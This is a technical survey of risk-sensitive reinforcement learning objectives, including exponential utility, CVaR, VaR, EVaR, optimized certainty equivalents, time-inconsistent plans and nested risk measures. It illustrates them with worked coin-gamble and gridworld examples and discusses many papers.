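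Suppose an agent with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 chooses between the safe 2 and the gamble at every step. It takes the safe 2 six times, until βγ^t falls below 0.164, and gambles from then on.

The same effect can undo protection against a disaster. In an example from Thoppe and colleagues, a safe action gives no reward, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a trap with a penalty of 10 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the trap's discounted penalties total 90. The risky action has the higher expected return, 0.917 against 0.826. An agent with β = 1/9 avoids it at first but, by the recursion above, starts taking it in fewer than 40 steps. The danger is as great then as before, but the total penalty, discounted to the start of the run, is less than 2.

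Jaquette stated in the 1970s that some optimal policy of this kind uses the same rule at every step after finitely many steps. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give a new proof for finite state and action spaces, because they found steps of the original hard to verify. They also show that for small enough β a single rule is optimal from the start. In the repeated coin choice, always gambling is optimal for any β below 0.164.

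The time at which the policy settles is usually unknown, so existing methods pick a late step, assume the agent maximizes the expected return from there on, and work backwards. Thoppe and colleagues object that this ignores the risk aversion that remains at that step. They instead build on a 1975 proposal by Evan Porteus that keeps β fixed at every step. The agent in their example then always refuses the risky action. However, fixing β changes the objective, and the best policy under the new objective need not have the highest exponential utility of the discounted return, even among stationary policies. Thoppe and colleagues prove that a stationary policy's value under the new objective never exceeds its true certainty equivalent.

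### Risk aversion as caution about the model

The entropic risk measure can also be written as a worst case over altered probabilities. If P is the original distribution of X, then

CE(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/β) · KL(Q‖P) }.

E_Q[X] is the expected return under an altered distribution Q. KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, the sum of Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over all outcomes x, which is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q becomes more different from P. One can picture an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for each change. The penalty is added because the opponent is minimizing; papers that minimize costs take a maximum and subtract the penalty. A larger β reduces the penalty for a given change and makes the agent more cautious.

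The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each return x by e^(−βx) and rescale the results to sum to 1. For the gamble between 0 and 5 with β = 0.3, this raises the probability of 0 from 0.5 to 0.82 and lowers the expected return from 2.5 to 0.91. Adding the penalty of 0.73 gives the certainty equivalent of 1.64.

For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², the opponent lowers the mean to μ − βσ² and incurs a penalty of βσ²/2. Adding the two gives a certainty equivalent of exactly μ − βσ²/2. Marthe and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which gives the lowered mean instead. The certainty equivalent lies βσ/2 standard deviations below the mean, which helps in interpreting β. With σ = 10 and β = 0.1, it is half a standard deviation below the mean, at roughly the 31st percentile.

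Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* shows that the equivalence also holds step by step. An agent with exponential utility and known transition probabilities chooses the same actions as one that maximizes expected return against an opponent who can alter those probabilities at every step but is penalized for the change, as measured by relative entropy. (The article multiplies the penalty by β, but the correct factor is 1/β.) Exponential utility therefore also protects against model errors that are small in relative entropy.

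The changes can be extreme when losses are large. In the trap example, suppose the agent with β = 1/9 takes the risky action once and then plays safe. The opponent raises the probability of the trap from 1% to 99.6%, and the certainty equivalent is −47.6, although the expected return at the original 1% is 0.1. An average that depends so heavily on rare outcomes also takes many samples to learn.

However, the opponent cannot give positive probability to an event that has probability zero in the original model, because the relative entropy would be infinite. If the model leaves out a disaster, no value of β protects the agent against it.

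## Conditional value at risk and other measures of the whole return

Many people find it easier to say which outcomes worry them than to choose a utility function. A hospital may care about the worst 5% of its treatments, and a bank about the loss it will exceed on one day in a hundred. Risk measures express such concerns directly. Backward induction on the original states cannot optimize most of these measures, but many reduce to expected-utility problems, which an agent can solve by tracking its past reward.

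### Three measures of the lower tail

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return. Since a quantile is not always unique, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines VaR as the largest z such that the return falls below z with probability at most α. An agent that always gambles in the coin example ends with 0, 4, 5 or 9, each with probability ¼, so its VaR at α = 0.5 is 5. Changing the 0 to −1,000 would leave the VaR at 5, because VaR does not depend on how low the returns below it are.

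Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the same agent with α = 1/2, the worst outcomes are 0 and 4, so the CVaR is 2. If an outcome straddles the boundary, only the part of its probability needed to reach α counts. CVaR is also the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. People in finance also call it expected shortfall or average value at risk, and international banking rules use it to set how much capital banks must hold against market risk.

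Entropic value at risk (EVaR) builds on exponential utility:

EVaR_α(X) = max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βX)] − (1/β) · ln(1/α) }.

The first term is the entropic risk measure, and the second is a penalty that shrinks as β grows. The user chooses only α, because β is whichever value maximizes the expression. For the agent that always gambles, the maximum is 0.98, at a β of about 0.47.

CVaR and EVaR also equal the expected return under the worst altered probabilities, but the opponent faces a limit instead of a penalty. Under CVaR, the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Under EVaR, the opponent may make any change with a relative entropy of at most ln(1/α). This includes every change that CVaR allows, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α.

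### Weights that depend on rank

VaR and CVaR are both distorted means. List the possible returns from worst to best as x₁, x₂ and so on, and let P_i be the probability of x_i or worse, with P₀ = 0. A distorted mean is

Σ x_i · [w(P_i) − w(P_{i−1})],

where w is a function that increases from 0 to 1. With w(p) = p this is the ordinary mean. CVaR uses w(p) = min(p/α, 1), and VaR uses a w that jumps from 0 to 1 at α.

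Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, replaces x_i in this sum with U(x_i). The weight of an outcome depends on how likely the worse outcomes are, so independence fails.

Economists wanted this freedom because of choices such as those in Maurice Allais's paradox. Many people prefer a sure million to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options. A w that is steep near 0 can fit both, because it gives a large extra weight to the 1% chance of nothing in the first choice but little weight to the difference between an 89% and a 90% chance of nothing in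 the second.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also divides outcomes into gains and losses around a reference point, and it counts losses more heavily than gains of the same size. It ranks losses from the worst up and gains from the best down, so rare extremes at either end get more weight than their probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimated parameters, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%. A lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 is then worth about 100, twice its mean.

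### Optimized certainty equivalents

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced a family of measures that is easier to optimize. For a function u, the optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) of an uncertain return X is

OCE_u(X) = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret η as an amount that the decision maker consumes today, and u gives the value of the uncertain remainder X − η. The function u must be concave and nondecreasing, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at 0. If u has a kink at 0, its slope must be at least 1 on the left and at most 1 on the right. These conditions ensure that the score of a sure amount is that amount, that adding c to every outcome adds c to the score, and that no gamble scores higher than its mean.

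| Objective | u(t) | Best η |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | t | Any |
| Entropic risk | (1 − e^(−βt))/β | The certainty equivalent |
| CVaR | min(t, 0)/α | The VaR |
| Mean minus half the variance | t − t²/2 up to t = 1, then ½ | The mean |

The last row holds only if X never exceeds its mean by more than 1. (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz print the two branches of u for CVaR the wrong way round.) VaR does not belong to the family because it can exceed the mean. For the agent that always gambles, VaR is 5 and the mean is 4.5. EVaR subtracts the charge from the OCE for each β and takes the largest result.

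For CVaR the definition becomes

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − X)⁺] },

where (η − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which X falls below the threshold η, or zero if it does not.

### Searching for the threshold

Finding the best policy for an OCE means maximizing over both the policy and η. Because the two maximizations can be done in either order, one can fix η, find the policy with the highest average of u(G − η), and repeat this for other values of η. With η fixed, u(G − η) is a utility function of the return, so the agent needs to know only its state and the reward collected so far. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott solved CVaR this way in 2011. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to all OCEs.

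Wang and colleagues track a single number, the budget b, which starts at η and falls by each reward received. One backward calculation over states and budgets covers every starting value η.

At α = 0.5, the score in the coin example is η minus twice the expected shortfall. Suppose the agent has a budget of b when it chooses. For b between 2 and 5, the safe option leaves a shortfall of b − 2 and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of b/2, so the gamble is better when b exceeds 4. The gamble is also better when b is above 5, and the safe option is at least as good when b is below 2. The budget is η after a reward of 0 and η − 4 after a reward of 4, which gives the following results.

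| η | After 0 | After 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 2 |
| 4.5 | Gamble | Safe | 2.25 |
| 5.5 | Gamble | Safe | 2.5 |
| 7 | Gamble | Safe | 1.5 |
| 9 | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |

The highest score is 2.5, for any η from 5 to 6. The best policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 4. Its return is 0 with probability ¼, 5 with probability ¼ and 6 with probability ½, so the worst half of its outcomes averages 2.5. The other three deterministic policies each have a CVaR of 2.

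The best policy for the square-root utility does the opposite. Under CVaR, a run that starts with a 0 is already in the worst half, so the agent takes the gamble because its higher mean raises the average of those runs. After a 4, the safe option reaches the threshold, and any further gain does not increase the CVaR. An agent that recalculated the CVaR of its remaining reward after the 0 would choose the safe option instead of following its original plan.

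The search over η has to cover the whole range. For a fixed policy the score is concave in η, but the best policy changes with η, and the maximum of several concave functions can have flat stretches and more than one peak. At α = 0.5, the score stays at 2 as η rises from 2 to 4, so a local search that starts at 3 finds no improvement and stops. At α = 0.45, the score falls from 2 to 1.78 before rising to 2.22.

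The level α affects only this last search, since the smallest expected shortfall for a given η does not depend on it. The same calculation therefore shows that the agent should play safe after a 0 if α is below 5/12 and always gamble if α is above 11/12. Between these levels, the policy with memory is best.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) applies the same reduction to any measure defined by optimizing, over some parameters, the expected value of a function of the total. For example, a weighted average of k CVaRs at different levels needs k thresholds instead of one. For EVaR, one can search over β, solving an exponential-utility problem for each value. Without discounting, these problems need no memory, so some optimal policy for EVaR needs none either. In the coin example at α = 0.5, always playing safe has an EVaR of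 2, while the best policy for CVaR has an EVaR of only 1.06.

Randomizing between policies cannot improve the CVaR. For each η, the score is linear in the return distribution, so choosing between two policies with a fair coin toss gives the average of their scores. The maximum over η therefore cannot exceed the better policy's CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this to restrict its search to deterministic policies on states and budgets.

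Randomizing can help when a measure favours the best outcomes. For example, if an objective averages the best half of outcomes, a certain return of 5 scores 5, and so does a 25% chance of 10 with 0 otherwise. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 10 with probability 1/8, 5 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which scores 6.25.

Bäuerle and colleagues cover such cases by planning over joint distributions of the state and the past reward. At each step, the planner chooses a rule that assigns a possibly random action to every combination of the two. The current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution, so the planning problem is deterministic and can be solved backwards from the value of the objective at the end. An optimal policy exists if the scores of a converging sequence of distributions cannot stay above the score of its limit by a fixed margin. The policy still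 uses only the time, the state and the past reward. Planning is the difficult part, because the space of distributions has about as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and past reward.

### Tracking a risk level instead

Past reward is continuous and can grow large, and several researchers considered the reduction too slow for practical use. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of past reward. They write their method for costs; the formulas here are the equivalents for rewards.

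Chow and colleagues again start from the opponent, who now alters the transition probabilities at every step. They prove that CVaR equals the lowest expected return the opponent can cause when the product of the factors by which it multiplies the probabilities along any run is at most 1/α. At α = 0.05, for instance, the opponent can make one transition 20 times as likely, or two transitions about 4.5 times as likely each. Calculating the CVaR step by step therefore requires tracking how much of this allowance is left.

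Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had shown how to do this for a fixed policy. If X is the return from the next step on, then

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of Σ q(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(X | s′).

Here ξ(s′) is the factor by which the opponent multiplies the probability of the next state s′. It lies between 0 and 1/α and must average 1, so that the altered probabilities still sum to 1. The new risk level αξ(s′) is the fraction of runs through s′ that belong to the tail.

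Chow and colleagues added a choice of action at each step:

V(s, α) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ q(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, αξ(s′)) }.

They calculated V on a grid of risk levels, interpolated between them, and concluded that a fine enough grid would give the optimal policy for every α at once. In the coin example the recursion is correct at every α. At α = 0.5, the opponent assigns level 1 to the state after a 0, so the agent maximizes its mean there and gambles. After a 4 the level is 0, so only the worst outcome matters and the agent plays safe. Later papers built on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

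### Why the recursion fails

Eight years later, Hau and colleagues proved that the recursion can give the wrong value and the wrong policy no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has a single decision and uses α = 0.5. The process starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

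With the safe option, the agent ends with 0 or 10, and the worst half of runs averages 0. With the gamble, it loses 50 in 20% of all runs, receives 10 in 50% and wins 100 in 30%, so the worst half averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The safe option therefore gives the highest possible CVaR, which is 0.

The recursion gives 4. Let ζ be the share of the tail that the opponent assigns to state A, which in this example is also the risk level in A. The safe option is worth 10 − 10ζ, and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50.

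| ζ | Safe | Gamble | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent chooses ζ. If the agent commits to the safe option, the opponent chooses ζ = 1 and the value is 0. If it commits to the gamble, the opponent chooses ζ = 0.4 and the value is −14. The agent's best commitment is therefore worth 0. The recursion reverses the order of moves because it takes the maximum over actions inside the minimum over ζ. The agent can then see ζ before acting, and gamble whenever the opponent puts too much of the tail in A. The opponent's best choice becomes ζ = 0.6, which gives a value of 4, more than any actual policy achieves.

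In general,

max over policies of min over ζ ≤ min over ζ of max over policies,

and the two sides can differ. Chow and colleagues had assumed that they were equal. The reduction to a threshold avoids the problem because it exchanges two maxima. A finer grid does not help, since the value of 4 comes from the exact formulas. The resulting policy can also be much worse than its reported value. At ζ = 0.6 the two actions tie, and an algorithm that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble returns a policy with a CVaR of −14.

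Evaluating a fixed policy still works. If the agent's actions do not depend on the risk level, the agent cannot respond to the opponent's choice, so the formula contains only a minimum and Pflug and Pichler's result is unaffected.

Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that when the actions do depend on the level, the recursion gives an upper bound on the policy's true CVaR. In the counterexample, one such policy gambles in A only if the risk level exceeds 0.6. The recursion assigns A a level of 0.6, at which the policy plays safe, and gives a value of 4. The policy's true CVaR is 0, the average of the worst half of its runs, which all lie in A. To represent this tail, the opponent would need ζ = 1, but the policy would then gamble, so no level gives both the right tail and the right action.

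Godbout and Durand also show that, in general, a single policy cannot be optimal for all starting levels. In a version of the counterexample with three actions in the first state, the optimal policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach this state with a level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level therefore cannot be optimal for all three. This does not rule out a method that targets one starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

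### Why value at risk is different

Hau and colleagues prove that a recursion over risk levels does find the best policy for VaR. Its one-step form is

VaR_α(X) = max over ζ of min over s′ of VaR_{ζ(s′)}(X | s′),

where the average of ζ(s′) over the next states may not exceed α. To guarantee a return of at least z with probability 1 − α, the agent can allow some chance of falling short in each next state, as long as these chances average at most α. The agent itself divides up this allowance, so the formula has a maximum over ζ where the one for CVaR has a minimum. The maximum over policies can change places with it, and the agent can then choose the best action in each state separately.

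In the counterexample at α = 0.2, the agent can allow a 40% chance of falling short in A and none in B. The gamble's VaR at level 0.4 is 100. B yields 10, so the VaR of the whole return is 10, compared with 0 for the safe option. The recursion correctly selects the gamble, even though the agent loses 50 in a fifth of all runs.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, turned this into a method that learns from samples without knowing the transition probabilities. Instead of dividing the allowance, the learner draws a risk level uniformly between 0 and 1 for each sampled next state and looks up the best quantile at that level. It then discounts these values, adds the reward, and takes the α-quantile of the results as its new estimate. The random draw works because a quantile at a uniformly random level has the same distribution as the return. They prove that a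 version with a finite grid of levels converges.

The 2023 article also shows that the EVaR recursion Ni and Lai published in 2022 gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues corrected the recursion for policy evaluation, but optimizing with the corrected version fails for the same reason as with CVaR. The search over β avoids this problem.

### Returning to past reward

The newer methods for CVaR mostly improve the older approach rather than repair the recursion over risk levels. Chávez and Li note that Chow and colleagues' equations hold only for evaluation, and base their own equations on past reward. Kim and Min (2026) use a different recursion, with one function for the value of the tail and another for its probability. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Kim and Min's method works only for finite horizons and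 requires the extra work of learning two functions.

*Reward Redistribution* removes a difficulty with Bäuerle and Ott's equation over an infinite horizon. Since no reward comes before the end of the run, a function that is zero everywhere satisfies the equation, and an algorithm that starts from zero stays there. The new method rewards the agent at each step for how much it reduces its shortfall. In the coin example with a threshold of 5.5, the safe option after a 0 is worth 2 and the gamble 2.5 on average. After a 4, the shortfall is 1.5 and any reward beyond that does not count, so the safe option is worth 1.5 and the gamble 0.75 on average. The resulting equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

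Discounting can make the budget grow indefinitely, but if no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, the algorithm can cap the budget at r_max/(1−γ) and −r_max/(1−γ) without changing the best policy. Above the upper limit, the return cannot reach the budget whatever the agent does, so the agent should maximize its expected return. Below the lower limit, no shortfall is possible, so every action is equally good.

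Rounding budgets to a grid with spacing Δ still changes the calculated CVaR by up to γΔ/((1−γ)α), which is 990Δ for γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take a spacing of about 0.0001, or two million budgets for each state if r_max is 1. This guarantee covers the worst case, and the experiments used far fewer budgets. In them, a robot crossed a small map, losing 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moved in an unintended direction. One run of the algorithm with 5,000 budgets gave policies for all values of α. As α fell, the robot's worst returns improved, and at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The experiments stored a separate value for every state and budget, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

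## Plans that change midway and risk measured at every step

In the coin example, the best policy for CVaR at α = 0.5 gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 4, for a CVaR of 2.5. But if the agent draws a 0 and then recalculates CVaR for the remaining reward alone, it prefers to play safe, which has a CVaR of 2, compared with 0 for gambling. An agent that follows this preference plays safe after either draw, and its CVaR measured from the start is only 2.

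### One reversal under two names

Economists would call this reversal another violation of the independence property. On its own, a sure 2 scores higher than the gamble. But when each option is mixed, with equal probability, with the 6 that the agent gets by playing safe after a 4, the mixture containing the gamble scores 2.5 and the one containing the sure 2 scores only 2.

A control theorist would call the same pair of judgements time-inconsistent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if the original solution is still optimal when the problem is solved again later, after some of the randomness has resolved. Here the choice is between the mixtures before the coin lands and between the bare options afterwards.

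An agent can change its behaviour depending on its luck without being inconsistent. The square-root agent gambles only after receiving a 4, but it planned to do so and still prefers to when the time comes, provided it counts the 4 it already has.

CVaR makes the agent gamble after bad luck, when the run is already in the worst half, because the agent then stops giving up reward for safety. It still does not seek risk, and would refuse a gamble with a mean below 2.

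### Is the reversal a fault?

An agent that keeps reapplying CVaR can end up worse off in every outcome. Before the toss, it would pay up to 0.5 for a device that forces it to keep to its plan; suppose it pays 0.3. After a 0, it would pay up to 2 to switch the device off; suppose it pays 1. It then ends with 0.7 after a 0 and 5.7 after a 4, whereas playing safe without paying would have given it 2 or 6. An agent that foresaw the second payment would not make the first.

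Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a more general argument with two premises, which they credit to Peter Hammond. Consistency means that the agent's choices in a decision tree together produce the lottery it ranks highest. Consequentialism means that each choice depends only on the options that remain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. By consequentialism, it also picks A when the choice arises only with probability p. By consistency, it must then rank a lottery that gives A with probability p at least as high as the same lottery with B in place of A. This is the independence axiom, which CVaR preferences violate, so an agent with those preferences has to give up one of the premises.

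Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism. He argues that it assumes branches can be evaluated separately, which people with non-expected-utility preferences deny. For them, a risk they ran that did not materialize is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not irrelevant. On this view, the agent that drew a 0 should still take into account the 4 it might have drawn, and so should gamble as planned.

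Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. After the toss she gives it to the winner and does not toss again, although she faces the same options as before. Gul and Lantto reply that such cases depend on fairness in handing out an indivisible prize and may reveal little about rational choice under risk. Etchart (2002) argues that the usual case against non-expected utility relies on mostly implicit assumptions, and Hill (2020) argues that the standard formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken.

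Gul and Lantto take a middle position, keeping consistency but replacing consequentialism with weaker conditions. One of these is that the best choice at one point must not depend on what the agent plans to do at another. They prove that this is equivalent to *betweenness*, which means that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is equally good too. CVaR violates even betweenness. At α = 0.5, a sure 2 and the return from always gambling both score 2, but a fair coin toss between them scores 1.5.

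### Holding the agent to its plan

Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, observe that requiring a plan to stay unchanged is vague until one specifies the criterion for the later stages. The reversal appears only if that criterion is CVaR at the original α.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a "precommitted" agent that adjusts α according to how lucky it has been, as Chow and colleagues' recursion does. Fixing the threshold η is simpler. With η = 5.5, the agent maximizes the expected utility of its total return, so it still prefers to gamble after a 0. It changes its plan only if it chooses η again midway.

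The problem of plans changing midway arises for programs that replan during the run, or that always pick the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. Gagne and Dayan call the second kind "fixed" CVaR, because α never changes, and trace it to methods that learn return distributions. A program that executes a stored policy cannot change its plan.

Precommitment also needs a starting point, since *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes it as always judging risk from "an initial, privileged state". A delivery trip has such a state, but a program that controls a power grid for years does not. Moving the starting point can change which action is right.

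### Applying the measure at every step

A nested objective avoids the reversal by applying the risk measure at each step to the value of what follows. A static objective applies it once, to the total. If ρ is the risk measure, the nested Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(s′)) },

where ρ scores the distribution of V(s′) over the next states s′. A random reward goes inside ρ together with the next value.

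In the coin example with CVaR at α = 0.5, the second step has value 2, because the safe option has value 2 and the gamble has value 0. The first step then leads to 0 + 2 or 4 + 2, and the worse half of these outcomes is 2, so the overall value is 2. The agent always chooses the safe option.

| Policy | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
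| Safe after 0, gamble after 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Always gamble | 2 | 0 |

The equation works because ρ has two properties. Better outcomes never lower the score, and adding c to every outcome adds c to the score. The first property means that improving the plan in any next state cannot lower the current state's score, so the agent can optimize each state separately and needs no memory.

Together they also make the equation a contraction. Suppose two estimates V and W differ by at most d in every state. Then V ≤ W + d, so ρ(V) ≤ ρ(W) + d, and the same holds with V and W exchanged. Discounting shrinks the gap to γd, and maximizing over actions cannot widen it. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution as fast as they do for the expected return. With γ = 0.99, 459 updates cut the initial error to less than 1%. Over an infinite horizon, the equation does not contain the step number,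 so the policy is stationary, meaning that the best action in a state is the same at every step.

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) proves these results for general state spaces. For bounded costs, it assumes little beyond the two properties, so the theorem covers nested VaR as well as nested CVaR. For unbounded costs, it requires ρ to be *coherent*. In terms of rewards, coherence adds the requirements that doubling every outcome doubles the score, and that the score of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their separate scores.

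In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Andrzej Ruszczyński had started from monotonicity and time consistency and derived the nested form, as Çavuş and Ruszczyński recount in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012). A measure with these properties may still depend on the whole history, which would make planning impractical. Ruszczyński therefore defined *Markov risk measures*, which depend on the past only through the current state. Such a measure takes the current state, the distribution of the next state and the value of each possible next state, and returns a single score.

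CVaR fits this definition, and α may vary with the state, so a designer can require more caution in dangerous states. Another example is the mean minus κ times the average shortfall below the mean, with κ between 0 and 1. For the gamble this equals 2.5 − 1.25κ, so the agent takes the safe option once κ exceeds 0.4. Value iteration and policy iteration still work, but evaluating a policy requires solving a nonsmooth equation instead of a linear system. Ruszczyński solved it with a version of Newton's method.

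### What nesting costs

A nested value generally differs from the risk of the total return, and it can be far more pessimistic. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent with α = 0.1 can accept a guaranteed loss of 4 or take a path where it loses 5 only after four unlucky transitions in a row, each with probability 0.1, so the chance of losing 5 is 1 in 10,000. If the agent otherwise ends with 0 or more, as it can by choosing cautiously along the way, the worst tenth of its runs averages about −0.005. But at each of the four steps, the unlucky transition makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so the nested value is −5, and an agent that maximizes the nested value takes the guaranteed loss of 4.

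Bäuerle and Glauner's interpretation of the nested objective explains this. For a coherent measure, the nested value is the expected return against an opponent who picks the worst allowed probabilities again at every step. Under CVaR of the total, the opponent can make a given run at most 1/α times as likely, but under nested CVaR that limit applies to each step separately. Even at a mild α of 0.9, the opponent can make a run of 100 steps almost 38,000 times as likely.

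The value can be infinite. Suppose a process costs 1 per step and continues with probability 0.9. It lasts 10 steps on average, and the longest half of the runs average 16.6 steps. Under nested CVaR with α = 0.5, the opponent can make continuation certain at every step, so the value is infinite. Çavuş and Ruszczyński study undiscounted processes that eventually stop, such as waiting for an organ transplant. They therefore need a stronger condition than ordinary stopping, which they call *risk-transience*.

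However, nesting is sometimes less cautious. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a certain 0 or to a gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.1 and wins 100 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the worst half of all runs averages −1. The nested calculation first values the gamble at 78, because its worst half is mostly wins. The worst half of the coin flip is then the certain 0, so the whole process has a nested value of 0 and the rare loss has no effect on the result.

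Nested values also depend on when the agent learns the outcome. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the loss of 5 would have a negligible effect on the score if a single draw decided it. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) say that standard economic models cannot combine indifference to this timing, time consistency, and separate attitudes to time and risk. They find conditions under which all three hold in a consumption and investment problem.

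Entropic risk without discounting is an exception, because its nested and static versions coincide. The two versions do not coincide for every OCE, although Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that they do. In the coin example, they give CVaR values of 2 and 2.5. With discounting, even the entropic versions differ. In an example that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from Jaquette, an agent with β = 1 and a discount factor of ½ chooses between two gambles at every other step. The first gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The nested agent takes the second gamble every time. The static agent takes it once, but discounting then shrinks the stakes, so it switches to the first, which has the higher mean.

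Gagne and Dayan compared the precommitted, fixed and nested versions of CVaR on a small grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom into lava costs 15. Every move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18:

- The precommitted agent heads right from every square, even beside the lava.
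- The fixed agent sets out to the right but turns back once it has slipped.
- The nested agent leaves on the left immediately.

A precommitted agent that started in the bottom row would also head left. Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted policy with Chow and colleagues' recursion over risk levels. That recursion can return a wrong policy, so the grid is more useful as an illustration of the three attitudes than as a measurement of them. At much higher or lower α, the three agents behave alike.

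### Applying a utility to the learning error

A nested objective can also come from a small change to a standard learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the gap between what the step suggests and the old estimate. It then moves the estimate by a fraction of that error. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass the error through a utility function u first:

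Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + step size · u(error).

The estimate settles at the number m for which E[u(X − m)] = 0, where X is the reward plus the discounted next value and X − m is the error. With u(x) = x, m is the mean, and with u(x) = 1 − e^(−βx), it is the entropic risk measure. A simple risk-averse choice of u multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. The gamble is then worth 2.5 · (1 − κ), so the agent chooses the safe option if κ exceeds 0.2.

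The method therefore optimizes a nested objective rather than the expected utility of the return. It does not need the transition probabilities. Shen, Tobia and colleagues prove that it converges if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the slope of u stays between two positive limits. An exponential u violates the last condition, so they truncate it at extreme values.

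The underlying theory comes from *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011), which lets the agent be risk-averse in some states and risk-seeking in others in order to describe people as well. In the later study, 30 volunteers played 80 rounds of an investment game with three linked decisions per round. A utility on the errors explained their choices much better than ordinary Q-learning, while a utility on the rewards gave only a slight improvement. Most players were risk-averse about positive errors and risk-seeking about negative ones. That pattern is useful for modelling human choices, but a concave u suits a designer who wants caution.

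### Choosing a formulation

A static risk measure suits tasks with a clear beginning and end, where people care about the total return and the operator can keep the agent on its original policy. The operator should check what the policy does after bad luck, since a person who takes over halfway may not accept a gamble that made sense at the start.

Nested measures suit processes without a natural starting point, agents that replan as they go, and models whose probabilities may be wrong at any step. Their α is harder to set because the risk in the total return is hard to infer from it. Its meaning also depends on the length of a step. A controller that switches from one decision per second to ten applies the measure ten times as often, so the same α represents a different attitude to risk. A choice of α can be checked by simulating the resulting policy and looking at the distribution of its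 total returns.

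## Which objectives can be learned from samples at all

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an operator who must deploy a policy after collecting a limited amount of data needs to know how much data is enough. A sufficient amount exists for the expected return, CVaR and exponential utility, but not for the worst possible return and several less extreme objectives.

### What the guarantee promises

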